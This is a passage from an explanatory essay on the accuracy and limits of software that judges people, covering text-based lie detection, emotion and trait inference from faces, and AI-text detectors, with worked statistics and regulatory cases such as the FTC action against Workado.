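A more serious problem is that researchers often can't be sure who lied. Only 12.46% of the reports used statements that someone could check, such as a description of a video that the researchers had also seen. In another 38%, researchers told people to lie or tell the truth but could not verify what they then wrote. People told to lie often use real memories, and people told to be honest sometimes embellish. In about 26% of the reports, researchers inferred who had lied from evidence such as a court's decision or the impressions of raters, who are poor at spotting lies.

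One popular lie-detection dataset has 121 video clips from trials, labelled by outcome. A defendant's statement counts as a lie if the verdict was guilty and as true if the defendant was acquitted, so high accuracy on these clips means agreement with the courts, including any wrongful convictions.

### From 74% to a coin toss

Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025), in *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, reached a much bleaker result than the meta-analysis. They asked people to argue for a given statement and to report whether they believed it. An argument counted as deceptive if the writer didn't believe the statement, whether or not it was true. By this definition, someone who thinks the sun goes round the earth but argues the opposite to seem educated is deceptive while stating a fact. Because people can talk themselves into a position, in later versions of the study the researchers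 asked participants about their beliefs before and after they wrote.

The researchers collected such arguments in German and English and tested simple models, older language models and LLMs. All stayed close to chance, although some did well on other collections. The signs of lying that psychologists have proposed, such as fewer details or fewer uses of "I", had almost no relation to whether the writer believed the argument. Some of these signs worked weakly in other collections, but the useful ones varied by collection.

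Both results can be right, because they concern different kinds of lie, collected in different ways. About 42% of the reports in the meta-analysis are about fake reviews. The most reused collection contains genuine hotel reviews from sites such as TripAdvisor and fake ones by paid online workers. The guests wrote for other travellers after a stay, while the workers wrote on request about hotels they may never have seen. A program can therefore score well by recognising the workers' style, but it may then fail on fake reviews by a hotel's owner. In the arguments about beliefs, everyone had the same task, so a program could not identify the liars by where their texts came from.

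Lies about beliefs may also be unusually hard to detect, because a person can argue for a view they reject without inventing any events, while someone who makes up a holiday has to invent details such as the weather and the food. The study is good evidence that lying has no general signature across all text, but it doesn't show that invented experiences can't be detected from text.

Loconte and Kleinberg (2025), in *When lies are mostly truthful*, asked about 1,000 people to describe an event from their lives and then to change the story for gain, for example by exaggerating the damage from a car accident to get more money. The changed stories were still about two-thirds true, and many of the lies drew on the writers' own past experiences. An LLM trained on such pairs told the two versions apart with 64% accuracy. Because both versions came from the same person and described the same event,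 the data lacked many of the accidental clues that inflate other results.

Models do worse on collections they were not trained on, as expected if they often learn the habits of one collection. In the meta-analysis, accuracy was 4.7 percentage points lower when researchers tested a model on a different collection. Researchers ran this test on only about 24% of the models. The average drop is modest, but some models fall to chance when the topic changes, for instance from opinions to plans.

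### LLMs as lie detectors

LLMs encode far more information about the world than older programs, which might help them detect implausible stories. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2025) tested three LLMs on transcripts of the trial clips, on the hotel reviews, and on 320 videos in which people described someone they liked or disliked, honestly or dishonestly. The researchers either put labelled examples in the instructions or trained the model further on labelled cases. Half or very nearly half of the cases in each collection were lies, so guessing would score about 50%.

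| Model | Trial clips | Descriptions of people | Hotel reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, with examples | 71.7% | 57.0% | 62.9% |
| Gemma 2, with examples | 71.7% | 55.1% | 64.8% |
| GPT-4o, with examples | 79.6% | 55.7% | 74.5% |
| Llama 3.1, trained further | 69.6% | 57.7% | 92.3% |
| Gemma 2, trained further | 75.2% | 66.6% | 90.3% |

With further training, Llama reached 92% on the reviews but only 58% on the descriptions of people. A much older kind of network reached 90% on the same reviews, so the high score has little to do with the power of LLMs. Fake reviews in this collection also resemble each other. When a program picked the ten reviews most similar to a fake one, about seven were fake.

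Giving the models images did not make them reliable. Two general-purpose video models that saw only the images scored between 50% and 52% on the trial clips and the descriptions of people. A smaller network trained on the trial clips reached 82% there from video alone, but the same design reached only 54% on the descriptions. If faces revealed lying in a general way, the gap between those two scores would probably be smaller.

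The models' explanations show why they fail. Miah and colleagues found that the LLMs treated vagueness as a sign of lying. Llama did this for 16 of the people's descriptions, 11 of which were truthful. One honest speaker said that friends had stopped seeing someone because of "that whole reason", without saying what the reason was. Such phrases are common in ordinary talk. Velutharambath and colleagues found the opposite bias in the arguments they studied. LLMs, including larger ones, called most of the arguments truthful and confused being correct with being honest. Asking the models to reason step by step pushed them towards calling arguments deceptive.

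None of these studies tested a model released in 2026, and the newest models may well do better. They should be good at finding contradictions in a long interview or comparing a claim with documents. Those abilities would be valuable for checking whether a statement is true, but judging honesty from wording alone is a different task. If an honest and a dishonest person would write the same argument, even a stronger model could not tell them apart from the text.

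### Better than people, but for what?

Defenders of automated lie detection can fairly answer much of this criticism by pointing to human performance. People who judge lies unaided are right about 54% of the time, barely better than chance, and professionals are often no better despite their confidence. The Skeptic's *Digital deception detection doesn't work*, published in December 2026, claims in its headline that AI is no better at spotting a liar than we are. For written statements, that understates what AI can do. The article is mostly about facial expressions, where its doubts have more support. It also describes a failed effort that didn't use machines, in which American airport security spent $900 million between 2007 and 2013 on training staff to look for 94 suspicious signs.

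The comparison between 74% and 54% overstates the machines' advantage, though. Most of the models had trained on lies from the same collection used to test them, whereas people usually judge without such practice. Specialists may also do better than 54%. Minkin and Brandner cite a study in which trained parole officers reached 76.7%, slightly more than iBorderCtrl's lie detector, and conclude that the detector would add nothing for experts. But the study tested parole officers rather than border guards, and used different lies, so it doesn't show that guards would beat the software.

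A person and a program together may not be more accurate than either alone. Loconte and colleagues cite experiments in which people made an accurate model's results worse by overruling it, and others in which people trusted a program too much. The iBorderCtrl team needed to test the guard and the score together, as with visa officers and flagged accounts.

An accuracy of 74% is most useful where lies are common, a mistake costs little and someone can check the answer. A review site could use it to choose which reviews to compare with booking records. It could also estimate how many reviews are fake without accusing anyone. If a is the accuracy for both fake and genuine reviews and f is the share that the program flags, then

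share of fakes = (f + a − 1) / (2a − 1)

If a program is 74.4% accurate and flags 40% of a site's reviews, about 30% of all the site's reviews are fake. This estimate is reliable only if the site has measured the program's accuracy on its own reviews, since accuracy measured on other reviews may be far off.

Insurance is a harder case. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 claims are exaggerated, and that a program has the 64% accuracy found for partly true stories. It would flag 64 exaggerated claims and 324 honest ones. Checking 388 claims at random would find only about 39 exaggerated ones. The program may therefore be useful if a check means asking for a repair bill, but an insurer that refused every flagged claim would wrongly refuse about five honest claims for each exaggerated one.

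Police interviews and asylum hearings lack these safeguards. Even if half of all suspects lied and the program really were 74% accurate, about one accusation in four would be false, and the officer often could not find out which. Loconte and colleagues suggest using software more modestly in such settings, to mark features that trained people already look for, such as verifiable details. An investigator can then check whether a receipt or witness mentioned in a statement exists.

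## Reading emotion and character from faces

Silent Talker, the lie detector in iBorderCtrl, is one of many programs designed to infer a person's state of mind from their face. Most of the others are meant to detect emotions, and companies have offered them to employers, schools and shops. Some researchers also try to infer lasting traits, such as sexual orientation, criminality or personality, from photographs.

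### Six emotions and a posed photograph

Most emotion software is based on a theory developed mainly by the psychologist Paul Ekman. The popular version of the theory is that people everywhere share six basic emotions (anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise), each with its own facial expression. If so, a program can detect anger by recognising a scowl. Microsoft sold a service on this basis. The company's website, quoted in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019), described emotions as "cross-culturally and universally communicated with particular facial expressions".

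EPIC's *Comments to Dutch DPA on Emotion Recognition Prohibition under EU AI Act* (2024), by an American privacy group, explains that emotion recognition programs find the face, measure features such as the position of the eyebrows, and compare these with examples that people have labelled with emotions. The measuring is the sounder part. Psychologists have long had a code for visible facial movements that makes no assumptions about feelings. Lowering the brows, for example, is unit 4, and pulling up the corners of the mouth is unit 12. Software agreed with expert coders more than 90% of the time on well-lit, posed pictures taken from the front, but its accuracy fell below 83% in a 2017 competition with everyday pictures. Programs have probably improved since then. But Barrett says in ACLU of Massachusetts' *Experts say “emotion recognition” lacks scientific foundation* that even algorithms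 that are very good at detecting movements are not equipped to infer what the movements mean.

For many collections of training pictures, researchers asked people to make an angry face, photographed them and labelled the picture "anger". Biometric Update's *Another wet blanket on heated claims about emotion recognition* traces training software this way to the 1990s. A model trained on such pictures learns what people think anger looks like, and it will do well on a benchmark of other posed pictures. When researchers asked students in several countries to pose emotions, the students largely agreed on the faces for anger, fear and surprise. People who felt these emotions made the expected faces much less often.

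Even posed expressions of the same emotion vary when the person has a situation in mind. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* examined photographs of actors who had received detailed scenarios. The actors portrayed only three of 13 emotions with moderate consistency: fear, happiness and surprise.

Developers can instead collect natural expressions and ask raters to label them, but the labels depend heavily on how the question is asked. People choosing from six emotion words tend to call a scowling face angry. When researchers told them stories about other states of mind, they matched scowling faces with "determined" or "puzzled". Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea interpreted the wide-eyed, gasping face that is supposed to show fear as a threat to attack.

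Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025), in *Faking It Isn't Making It*, argue that the field has confused two questions, how people respond to the look of an expression and how accurately they infer the feeling behind it. Posed photographs can help answer the first question but not the second, because the person in the picture may not have felt the emotion shown.

### How often angry people scowl

Barrett and her four co-authors held very different theories of emotion. They spent two years reviewing more than 1,000 papers to find out whether the popular theory was good enough for the ways companies, courts and doctors use it.

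The review applies three tests. Reliability is how consistently people make the expected face when they have the emotion, which corresponds to a classifier's recall. Specificity is how rarely they make that face when they don't have the emotion, so high specificity means few false positives. Generalisability is whether the results hold for other people, cultures and situations. Under the thresholds the review adopts, a rate of 70% to 90% is strong evidence for the theory, and 20% to 39% is weak evidence.

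The Waisman Center (2019) quotes Barrett as saying that people scowl about 25% of the time when they are angry. At other times they might cry, smile, or widen their eyes and gasp. Across the six emotions, people made the expected face in 22% of emotional episodes on average, ranging from 11% to 35% for individual emotions. Happy people often don't make the expected face either. Only 8 of 55 winning judo fighters in one study, and 25 of 119 in another, gave the full smile with wrinkled eyes that is supposed to show real joy. Interacting with the audience predicted this smile better than the winners' self-reported happiness did.

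Specificity is largely unknown, because most studies don't report how often people make a facial expression without feeling the corresponding emotion. On generalisability, the reviewers found no study that had systematically measured the expressions people in small, remote societies make spontaneously when they feel an emotion.

An employer or a police officer needs to reason in the opposite direction, from the scowl to the anger. This calls for the same formula as precision. Suppose that a man is angry 5% of the time, scowls during 25% of that time, and scowls during 5% of the rest, perhaps because he is concentrating. Then

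share of scowls that are angry = (0.25 × 0.05) / (0.25 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 21%

Only the 25% figure in this example comes from research, but the example shows how a scowl can be informative and still be poor evidence of anger. Seeing him scowl makes it about four times as likely that he is angry. But software that equated scowling with anger would be wrong about four scowls in five, and would miss three-quarters of the time he was angry.

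All of this research depends on knowing who was really angry, which is difficult to establish. According to the review, no pattern of heart rate, sweating or brain activity reliably identifies an emotion, so most studies rely on what people report feeling. A company trying to prove that its product reads feelings would have the same difficulty, as would a critic trying to prove that it never can.

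In their review, Barrett and colleagues found that people make most of the expected facial expressions more often than chance would predict, and they stress that facial movements carry plenty of information. They object to reading a feeling from the face alone, without knowing the person or the situation. EPIC's summary of the review, "Put simply, it doesn't work", therefore understates what it found.

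### Researchers who find more regularity

The average of 22% comes from an early version of a meta-analysis that pooled 76 studies with 4,487 participants. It also found an average correlation of 0.31 between the intensity of the expected facial movements and the emotion. Durán and Fernández-Dols published the final version as *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (2021). A reply, *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), disputes their conclusion that there is no meaningful association. It argues that the same data show an association up to 1.5 times as large as the average effect in social psychology, and larger than 76% of the pooled effects reported across personality and social psychology.

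The two sides are using different standards. One way to see what a correlation is worth in practice is to compare two people. If both measurements follow a bell curve and r is their correlation, then

chance that the person who is higher on one measurement is also higher on the other = 1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

If scowling and anger have a correlation of 0.31, there is a 60% chance that whichever of two people scowls more is the angrier one. The chance would be 50% with no correlation and 100% with a perfect one. Psychologists can reasonably count a correlation of 0.31 as a substantial finding about people in general, but an interviewer who wants to know how one candidate feels would be wrong two times in five.

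Larger studies have found more regularity than the early ones. Bownds (2020), in *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide*, reposts the abstract of a study by Cowen and colleagues, which used machine learning to analyze about six million videos from 144 countries. Particular expressions tended to occur in similar situations, such as weddings or fireworks, around the world. This is good evidence against the idea that expressions are arbitrary local customs. But the software learned its expression labels from raters, and nobody asked the people in the videos what they felt.

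In *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, people in North America, Europe and Japan watched 2,185 evocative videos and reported their feelings. Their faces predicted the average feeling about a video "with remarkable accuracy", and facial movements had largely the same meaning across the cultures, although Japanese expressions were often subtler. Individuals varied a great deal, but their differences average out across an audience. A film studio could therefore identify a sad scene from its viewers' faces, but a school could not tell from one pupil's face whether she was sad.

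Supporters of basic emotion theory have also revised it. In Emotion Researcher's *Debate*, Keltner and Cordaro accept that some emotions have no distinct facial expression, and they add voice, gaze, posture and touch as signals of emotion. Software that analyses only faces therefore relies on a version of the theory that some of its leading defenders have given up.

### Models that also see the situation

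If a face alone lacks context, models that take in words, pictures and sound together should do better. *Human-like Affective Cognition in Foundation Models* (2024) gave LLMs descriptions of situations, in some experiments with a facial expression added. Adding the face raised the models' agreement with most human participants about the person's emotion by 8.9 percentage points. But when Claude had to infer how a situation had turned out, adding faces lowered its agreement with people from 87% to 73% in one set of stories.

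A high score on a task that describes a person's situation doesn't show that the model can read faces. If the description says that a woman has just lost her job, a model can guess that she is sad without seeing her. Using context may be the sensible way to judge emotions, and people do it too, but a high score earned that way can't show that a product works when it looks only at her face.

In *GPT-4o reads the mind in the eyes* (2024), OpenAI's model beat 51 adults at matching pictures of eyes with words for mental states, but it did significantly worse than people with the pictures upside down. The pictures came from magazines, and the test may have been in the model's training data. Either way, the test's makers set the correct answers by deciding what each posed face should mean.

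*Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models* (Hallmen, Deuser and colleagues, 2026) shows that researchers can easily under-claim too. It re-examined a benchmark whose makers had concluded that general-purpose models were on average no better than guessing at rating 40 emotions in faces. The instructions had required exactly 25 emotions for every face, so a model that detected only three had to list 22 more. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored −0.001 with these instructions and 0.432 with others, on a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

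Hallmen and colleagues asked eleven fairly small models that anyone can download about one emotion at a time, and used the probability that each model gave to the answer "yes". For the five emotions on which psychology experts agreed most, the models' average agreement with an expert was 0.553, compared with only 0.468 between two experts. That is impressive for models of this size. But across all 40 emotions the experts' agreement was only 0.202. The faces also came from image generators, so there were no real feelings to identify. Hallmen and colleagues say that the ratings record how observers perceive an expression.

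On a different benchmark, for models that process sound or video, *From Surface to Depth* (2026) reports 57% accuracy for Qwen3.8-Max, a very large 2026 model. Most of the older and smaller models scored between 26% and 46%. A small model built for the task beat its best competitor by about eight points. Models are getting better at matching benchmark labels, but this means they are getting better at recognizing what people feel only if the labels come from those people themselves.

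### Job interviews, Microsoft and the EU ban

HireVue sells software that records job candidates answering standard questions and can score the recordings. EPIC (2021) reports that the company claimed to measure candidates' "cognitive ability", "psychological traits", "emotional intelligence" and "social aptitudes". In 2019 EPIC complained to the US Federal Trade Commission that these tools were unproven, invasive and prone to bias. HireVue stopped analysing faces in 2020, and EPIC reported the company's announcement in January 2021.

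HireVue's own figures are more damaging than the complaint. Kahn (2021), in *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit*, reports that nonverbal data contributed about 0.25% of a model's predictive power in most cases, and 4% for jobs with a lot of customer contact. Lindsey Zuloaga, HireVue's chief data scientist, explains in SHRM's *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening* that what people say and what their faces do often "align closely". Smiling may well go with success in a shop job, but the applicant's words already carry most of the same information. HireVue's chief executive told SHRM that visual analysis had come to contribute so little that it wasn't worth the public concern.

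HireVue deserves some credit for measuring the contribution and acting on the result. It also hired an outside auditor, who was mostly favourable about the company's efforts against bias but recommended checking how the system treats different accents. Raji and colleagues point out that audits of hiring tools generally check whether a tool selects enough people from each group, and rarely whether it predicts anything about the job. A tool that chose people at random would pass the first check. Kahn fairly adds that human interviewers are also bad at predicting who will do well.

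In June 2022, Microsoft announced that its face analysis service would no longer estimate emotional states, or attributes such as age and gender. New customers lost access immediately and existing ones a year later. The company cited the lack of scientific agreement on what emotions are, the difficulty of generalising across regions and groups, and privacy. It made an exception for Seeing AI, an app that describes the surroundings to blind people. Its users are in the room, know the situation and can treat "she looks happy" as a description of a face.

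The EU went further with its AI Act, which since 2 February 2025 has banned systems that infer people's emotions at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban also protects job applicants. The law's preamble gives a scientific reason as well as a moral one. It says that expressions vary across cultures and situations, and even within one person, and it names limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability as the main faults of such systems. Barrett and colleagues had listed the same three shortcomings in their review.

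The ban covers only inferences from biometric data, such as a face, a voice or a way of walking. An employer may use software that guesses an employee's mood from the wording of her emails, although strangers and LLMs often misjudge the emotions of people who write online posts. The law doesn't count pain and tiredness as emotions, so software may monitor whether a lorry driver is falling asleep. Shops may analyse their customers' faces, subject to the Act's rules for high-risk systems. The science is no stronger in a shop than in a classroom, so the limits of the ban make more sense as a judgement about power, since pupils and employees can't easily refuse. EPIC wants the ban extended to every setting. As an example of what schools might otherwise buy, it cites a Chinese firm that combined emotion recognition with marks and applied the label "falsely earnest type" to pupils who listened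 attentively but did badly.

### Two dating photographs

Wang and Kosinski's *Deep Neural Networks Are More Accurate Than Humans...* (2018) is the best-known study that infers a lasting trait from faces, in this case sexual orientation. The researchers collected 35,326 photographs that white men and women had posted on an American dating site, and took each person's orientation from the sex of the partners they were looking for. An existing face recognition network turned each photograph into a list of numbers, and a simple statistical model learned which combinations of numbers went with which orientation.

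With one photograph per person, the program distinguished gay from straight men with 81% accuracy and gay from straight women with 71%. Human judges reached 61% for men and 54% for women. With five photographs per person, the program's accuracy rose to 91% for men and 83% for women.

The figures are values of ROC AUC, so they measure how often the program picks the gay man from a pair in which exactly one man is gay. Nobody outside a laboratory has this task, because it requires someone to know already that only one of the two is gay. Many readers mistakenly took the result to mean that the program recognises 91% of gay men.

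In a more realistic example, Wang and Kosinski ranked 1,000 men, 70 of them gay, by the classifier's score based on five photographs of each man.

| Men with the highest scores | Gay | Straight | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10 | 9 | 1 | 90% | 13% |
| Top 30 | 23 | 7 | 77% | 33% |
| Top 100 | 47 | 53 | 47% | 67% |

The ranking is much better than chance, since 100 men chosen at random would include only about seven who are gay. But anyone who treated the top 100 as gay would be wrong about most of them and would miss 23 gay men. The results would be worse with a single photograph per man.

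Wang and Kosinski suggested that the program might have detected the effects of hormones before birth, which could influence both sexual orientation and the shape of the face. Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell offered a simpler explanation in *Do Algorithms Reveal Sexual Orientation or Just Expose Our Stereotypes?* (2018). People choose their dating photographs, and gay and straight people differ on average in make-up, hair, glasses and beards. They may also hold the camera differently. The jaw looks larger in a picture taken from slightly below and smaller in one taken from above, so a program could treat a difference in camera angle as a difference in face shape.

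The critics tested this by surveying 8,000 Americans. Given a pair of women, one gay and one straight, they could tell which was which 63% of the time just from whether each wore eyeshadow. Six more questions, about things like lipstick, hair length and working outdoors, raised the figure to 70%. The program had reached 71% with a photograph. The survey doesn't prove that the program used the same cues, but no theory about facial bones is needed to explain the program's accuracy.

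Wang and Kosinski replied that the network they used had been built to recognise the same person in different pictures, and so should largely ignore lighting, expression and pose. They also said they had built no new tool and wanted to warn people about a threat to their privacy. A replication supports each side in part. Leuner's *A Replication Study* (2019) used 20,910 new photographs from dating sites and reached 68% for men and 77% for women. Deliberate changes to make-up, glasses, beard or the angle of the head made little difference, and the angle was not related to orientation, which counts against part of the critics' explanation. But a model given only heavily blurred pictures still reached 63% and 72%. Blurring hides the shape of the nose but leaves colours and brightness, so apparently much of the information has little to do with anatomy.

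Kosinski, Khambatta and Wang later tried to remove such cues in a study of political views. They photographed 591 people in a laboratory, with neutral expressions and no make-up or jewellery, and allowed for age, sex and ethnicity. An algorithm's predictions still correlated at 0.22 with the participants' political orientation, and human raters did about as well. By the formula for pairs, a correlation of 0.22 means correctly picking the more conservative of two people 57% of the time. Faces may therefore contain some information about attitudes that grooming doesn't explain, but far less than the headlines about dating photographs suggested.

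Kou and colleagues say the claim that networks can "detect sexual orientation from facial images" rests on reductive assumptions about sexuality. They are right to object to the word "detect", because the program sorted photographs by a correlation that may not hold in another country or on passport pictures. The warning about privacy still holds, though. A government that persecutes gay people would not care whether the program relied on jaw shape or eyebrow makeup, and men wrongly identified as gay would suffer too. The EU's AI Act bans systems that infer sexual orientation or political opinions from individuals' biometric data.

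### Criminal faces and white collars

In May 2020 Harrisburg University in Pennsylvania announced a forthcoming paper on software that it said could predict whether someone was a criminal from a picture of their face, "with 80 percent accuracy and with no racial bias". More than 2,000 researchers and others signed an open letter asking Springer Nature not to publish it. Springer Nature replied that it had already rejected the paper after peer review, and the university withdrew the announcement. Outsiders could not examine the data, so they cannot interpret the 80% figure.

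An earlier study shows how such a figure can arise. In 2016 Wu and Zhang reported about 90% accuracy in separating identity photographs of 730 convicted Chinese men from those of 1,126 men without convictions. Critics noticed that in the paper's printed examples, the men without convictions wore white collars and seemed to smile slightly, while the convicted men did not. The two sets of photographs also came from different sources. A program could learn to separate them by such differences without learning anything about criminality, just as one can recognise fake hotel reviews by the style of the people paid to write them. Testing the program on held-back photographs from the same two sources would not reveal the mistake.

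The label records only what courts decided, as in the trial videos used to test lie detectors, and better photographs would not fix that. Convictions depend on where police patrol, whom they stop and who can afford a good lawyer, and many people who commit crimes are never caught. The label therefore includes any racial bias in convictions, so the promise of "no racial bias" was implausible.

Raji and colleagues class inferring criminality from appearance as a conceptually impossible task, meaning that no plausible connection exists between the data and the target. That is right about criminal character, but it would be an under-claim to say that no program could beat chance. A photograph shows a person's sex and approximate age, and young men receive more convictions than old women. A program could therefore score well above 50% on a mixed set of faces from age and sex alone.

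### Personality from a LinkedIn photograph

Research on personality is more careful and closer to commercial use. In *AI Personality Extraction from Faces* (2025), Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues applied an algorithm to the LinkedIn photographs of 96,000 people with business degrees. It estimated the "Big Five" personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The estimates helped predict the rank of people's business schools, their pay and their seniority. The estimates were only weakly related to marks and test scores, but added about as much to the predictions. The researchers suggest the method could suit hiring because candidates may find it harder to manipulate than a questionnaire, but warn that it raises concerns about discrimination and personal autonomy.

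The measurement claim depends on how well a photograph reveals personality. The method comes from *Assessing the Big Five Personality Traits Using Real-Life Static Facial Images* (Kachur and colleagues, 2020), in which 12,447 volunteers filled in a questionnaire and uploaded pictures of themselves. The program's estimates had an average correlation of 0.24 with the volunteers' answers, which means it would rank two people correctly on a trait 58% of the time. The correlation is real and has plausible explanations. For example, a conscientious person may take more trouble over a photograph.

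The link with pay doesn't show that the estimates capture personality. Recruiters look at LinkedIn photographs too. If they favour a certain kind of face, people with that face will earn more whatever their personalities, and the algorithm will appear to have found a trait that leads to success. People with good jobs can also more easily afford a good photograph. Statistical controls can remove only the influences that researchers have thought of and can measure. An employer who hired by the score could strengthen the preference that made the score predictive.

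Suppose that an employer wants conscientious staff and rejects every applicant whose photograph gets a below-average score. With a correlation of 0.24, the formula for pairs also implies that about 58% of the rejected applicants would be less conscientious than average and 42% would be more conscientious. An economist who studies 96,000 careers can tolerate such errors because they largely cancel out in the averages, but they don't cancel out for a rejected applicant, who would probably never learn that the reason was a photograph.

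## Software that accuses people of cheating: AI-text detectors and a UK language test

Whether a language model wrote an essay is a question of fact, unlike whether the essay is hateful or its author is conscientious. A tester can have a model write 1,000 essays, collect another 1,000 from before such models existed, and count a detector's mistakes. AI-text detectors are therefore easier to test than most software that judges people, and some work very well. But schools and universities usually want to catch cheats, and the origin of a text doesn't by itself show that anyone cheated.

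### Predictable words and paired texts

Some detectors measure how predictable a text is. A language model gives every possible next word a probability, and text written by such a model tends to consist of words with high probabilities. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) describes the simplest version, which averages the logarithms of these probabilities:

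average log-likelihood = (1/n) × Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)

Here wᵢ is a word, n is the number of words, and p is the probability a language model assigns to the word given the words before it. The detector flags a text if the average log-likelihood is above a threshold. Perplexity is the same measure on another scale, e^(−average log-likelihood). If every word had a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity would be 20. Lower perplexity means a more predictable text. Some detectors also measure burstiness, which is how much the predictability varies across the text.

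The trouble is that people can write predictably too, especially if they have a small vocabulary or follow a fixed format.

Other detectors are classifiers trained on human and machine writing. The developers of Pangram, a commercial detector, pair human texts with closely similar ones that they generate with a language model. This makes it harder for the classifier to succeed by recognising a topic or a source, as programs could with the fake hotel reviews. They also look for human texts that the classifier wrongly flags and use them for further training.

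Buyers can't always find out which method a detector uses. The research institute Epoch AI says another commercial detector, GPTZero, relies on perplexity and burstiness, while *Policies Permitting LLM Use* describes it as a neural network trained on human and machine text.

Early detectors did badly. OpenAI released one in January 2023 and withdrew it six months later. By the company's own figures, it caught 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human text. In the same year, Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 English-test essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged more than half of these essays, but very few essays by American schoolchildren. Both results were important warnings, but quoting them as facts about today's detectors would be an under-claim of the kind Bowman described.

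### Workado's 98%

Workado, an Arizona company formerly called Content at Scale AI, sold a detector mainly to marketers, some of whom wanted to know whether their AI-written copy would pass as human. It advertised 98.3% accuracy on text from ChatGPT, Claude and other models, and said it had trained the detector on blog posts, Wikipedia entries and essays. One advertisement presented false alarms as a strength, saying the detector "will even flag human-written text as AI if it sounds robotic".

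The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against deceptive advertising, investigated Workado. According to the complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, the company had neither built nor trained the underlying classifier. It used a free one that two Norwegian students, Sivesind and Winje, had made for an undergraduate thesis on machine-written academic text. In the thesis, *Machine-generated text-detection by fine-tuning of language models*, they report training it on 20,000 research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. It was 98.2% accurate on other abstracts from the same collection. The students labelled this result "in-domain", meaning that it applied to the kind of text used in training. They had also published classifiers trained partly or wholly on Wikipedia text, which would have come closer to what Workado advertised.

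The students' results for non-academic text were much worse. The best accuracy was 74.5%, and the classifier caught only 53.2% of the AI-written texts. The FTC gave the second figure as the accuracy when it announced the case in April 2025, and one of its officials said that the product "did no better than a coin toss". This understates what the classifier could do, because 53.2% is its recall. If both figures come from the same test, and half of the texts in it were human, then

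false positive rate = 1 + recall − 2 × accuracy = 1 + 0.532 − 2 × 0.745 ≈ 4%

A coin toss would have flagged half of the human texts. The complaint makes the comparison more carefully, applying it to marketers who want to know whether a detector would catch their AI-written copy. For them, the relevant figure is recall.

Workado settled, so no court ruled on the allegations. The FTC's commissioners voted 3–0 for the order, which became final in August 2025. The order forbids Workado to make claims about a detector's effectiveness without what the FTC calls "competent and reliable evidence". As proposed in the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025), it lasts 20 years, also covers image and video detectors, and requires Workado to describe its evidence on its website within a day of making a claim.

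The 98% figure was a sound result for research abstracts, and the students had reported it as such. Workado over-claimed when it applied the figure to marketing copy and to models that nobody had tested.

### A detector that passed

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, ran the kind of test that Workado had skipped. They collected 1,992 human passages written before 2020: extracts from novels, news articles, blog posts, product reviews, restaurant reviews and résumés. Four LLMs each wrote a counterpart to every passage, with similar content and length. Jabarian and Imas gave all these texts to three commercial detectors and an older open one trained on the output of GPT-2, a 2019 model. The table shows the results when a score of 0.5 or more counts as AI. The ranges in the last column cover the four LLMs.

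| Detector | Human text flagged | AI text missed |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.0% | 1.3% to 2.7% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3% to 2.9% |
| OriginalityAI | 0.1% | 2.7% to 37.3% |
| Open detector (RoBERTa) | 95.0% | 0.5% to 1.8% |

The open detector missed almost no AI text because it flagged nearly everything. Jabarian and Imas also put the AI passages through StealthGPT, a "humanizer" that rewrites text to evade detection. GPTZero then missed about half or more of the passages in most categories, while Pangram still caught nearly all of the longer ones. Pangram's false positive rate was higher on passages of fewer than 50 words, with a maximum of 2.5% for restaurant reviews.

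A score of 0.5 doesn't mean the same thing for every detector, so Jabarian and Imas propose a fairer comparison, which they call a policy cap. An institution first decides the largest share of human texts that it is willing to flag wrongly, x. Each detector's threshold τ is then set to satisfy

false positive rate(τ) ≤ x, with the share of AI text missed as small as possible

With the cap at 0.5%, Pangram was the only detector that met it without missing much more AI text. Even with the cap at 0.01%, Pangram missed only about 1% of the text from most models.

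The sample is too small to test the strictest cap, 0.01%. One mistake in 1,992 passages is already 0.05%, so a detector can meet the cap only by making no mistakes, and even then its true error rate could be about 0.15%. Jabarian and Imas also chose some thresholds on the same texts they used for testing, which favours every detector. In one such analysis, Pangram's best threshold was 0.002 for restaurant reviews and 1.0 for novels, which a buyer would not know in advance.

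But larger and later tests support the low false positive rate. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) ran a newer version of Pangram on 20,100 web pages from a control period when almost no AI text was expected, and Pangram flagged two. Epoch AI found no false positives for Pangram or GPTZero among 495 passages by 99 published authors. In *Synthetic Sources* (2026), both detectors correctly classified all 200 human texts and all 200 texts from recent LLMs.

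This is a great improvement on 2023. Suppose a university receives 10,000 essays, of which a model wrote 1,000. OpenAI's old classifier would flag 260 of those and 810 human-written ones, so only 24% of its flags would be correct. A detector that flags 0.5% of human texts and misses 1% of AI texts would flag 990 machine-written essays and 45 human-written ones, so about 96% of its flags would be correct.

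For an honest student, the risk adds up over a degree. If a detector flags 0.5% of human essays and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag in 40 essays is

1 − (1 − 0.005)⁴⁰ ≈ 18%

At one error in 10,000, the rate found for web pages, the figure would be 0.4%. Errors are probably not independent, because a student whose style sets off the detector once is likely to set it off again. Fewer students would then be wrongly flagged, but some would be flagged repeatedly, and the same mistake made twice would look like confirmation.

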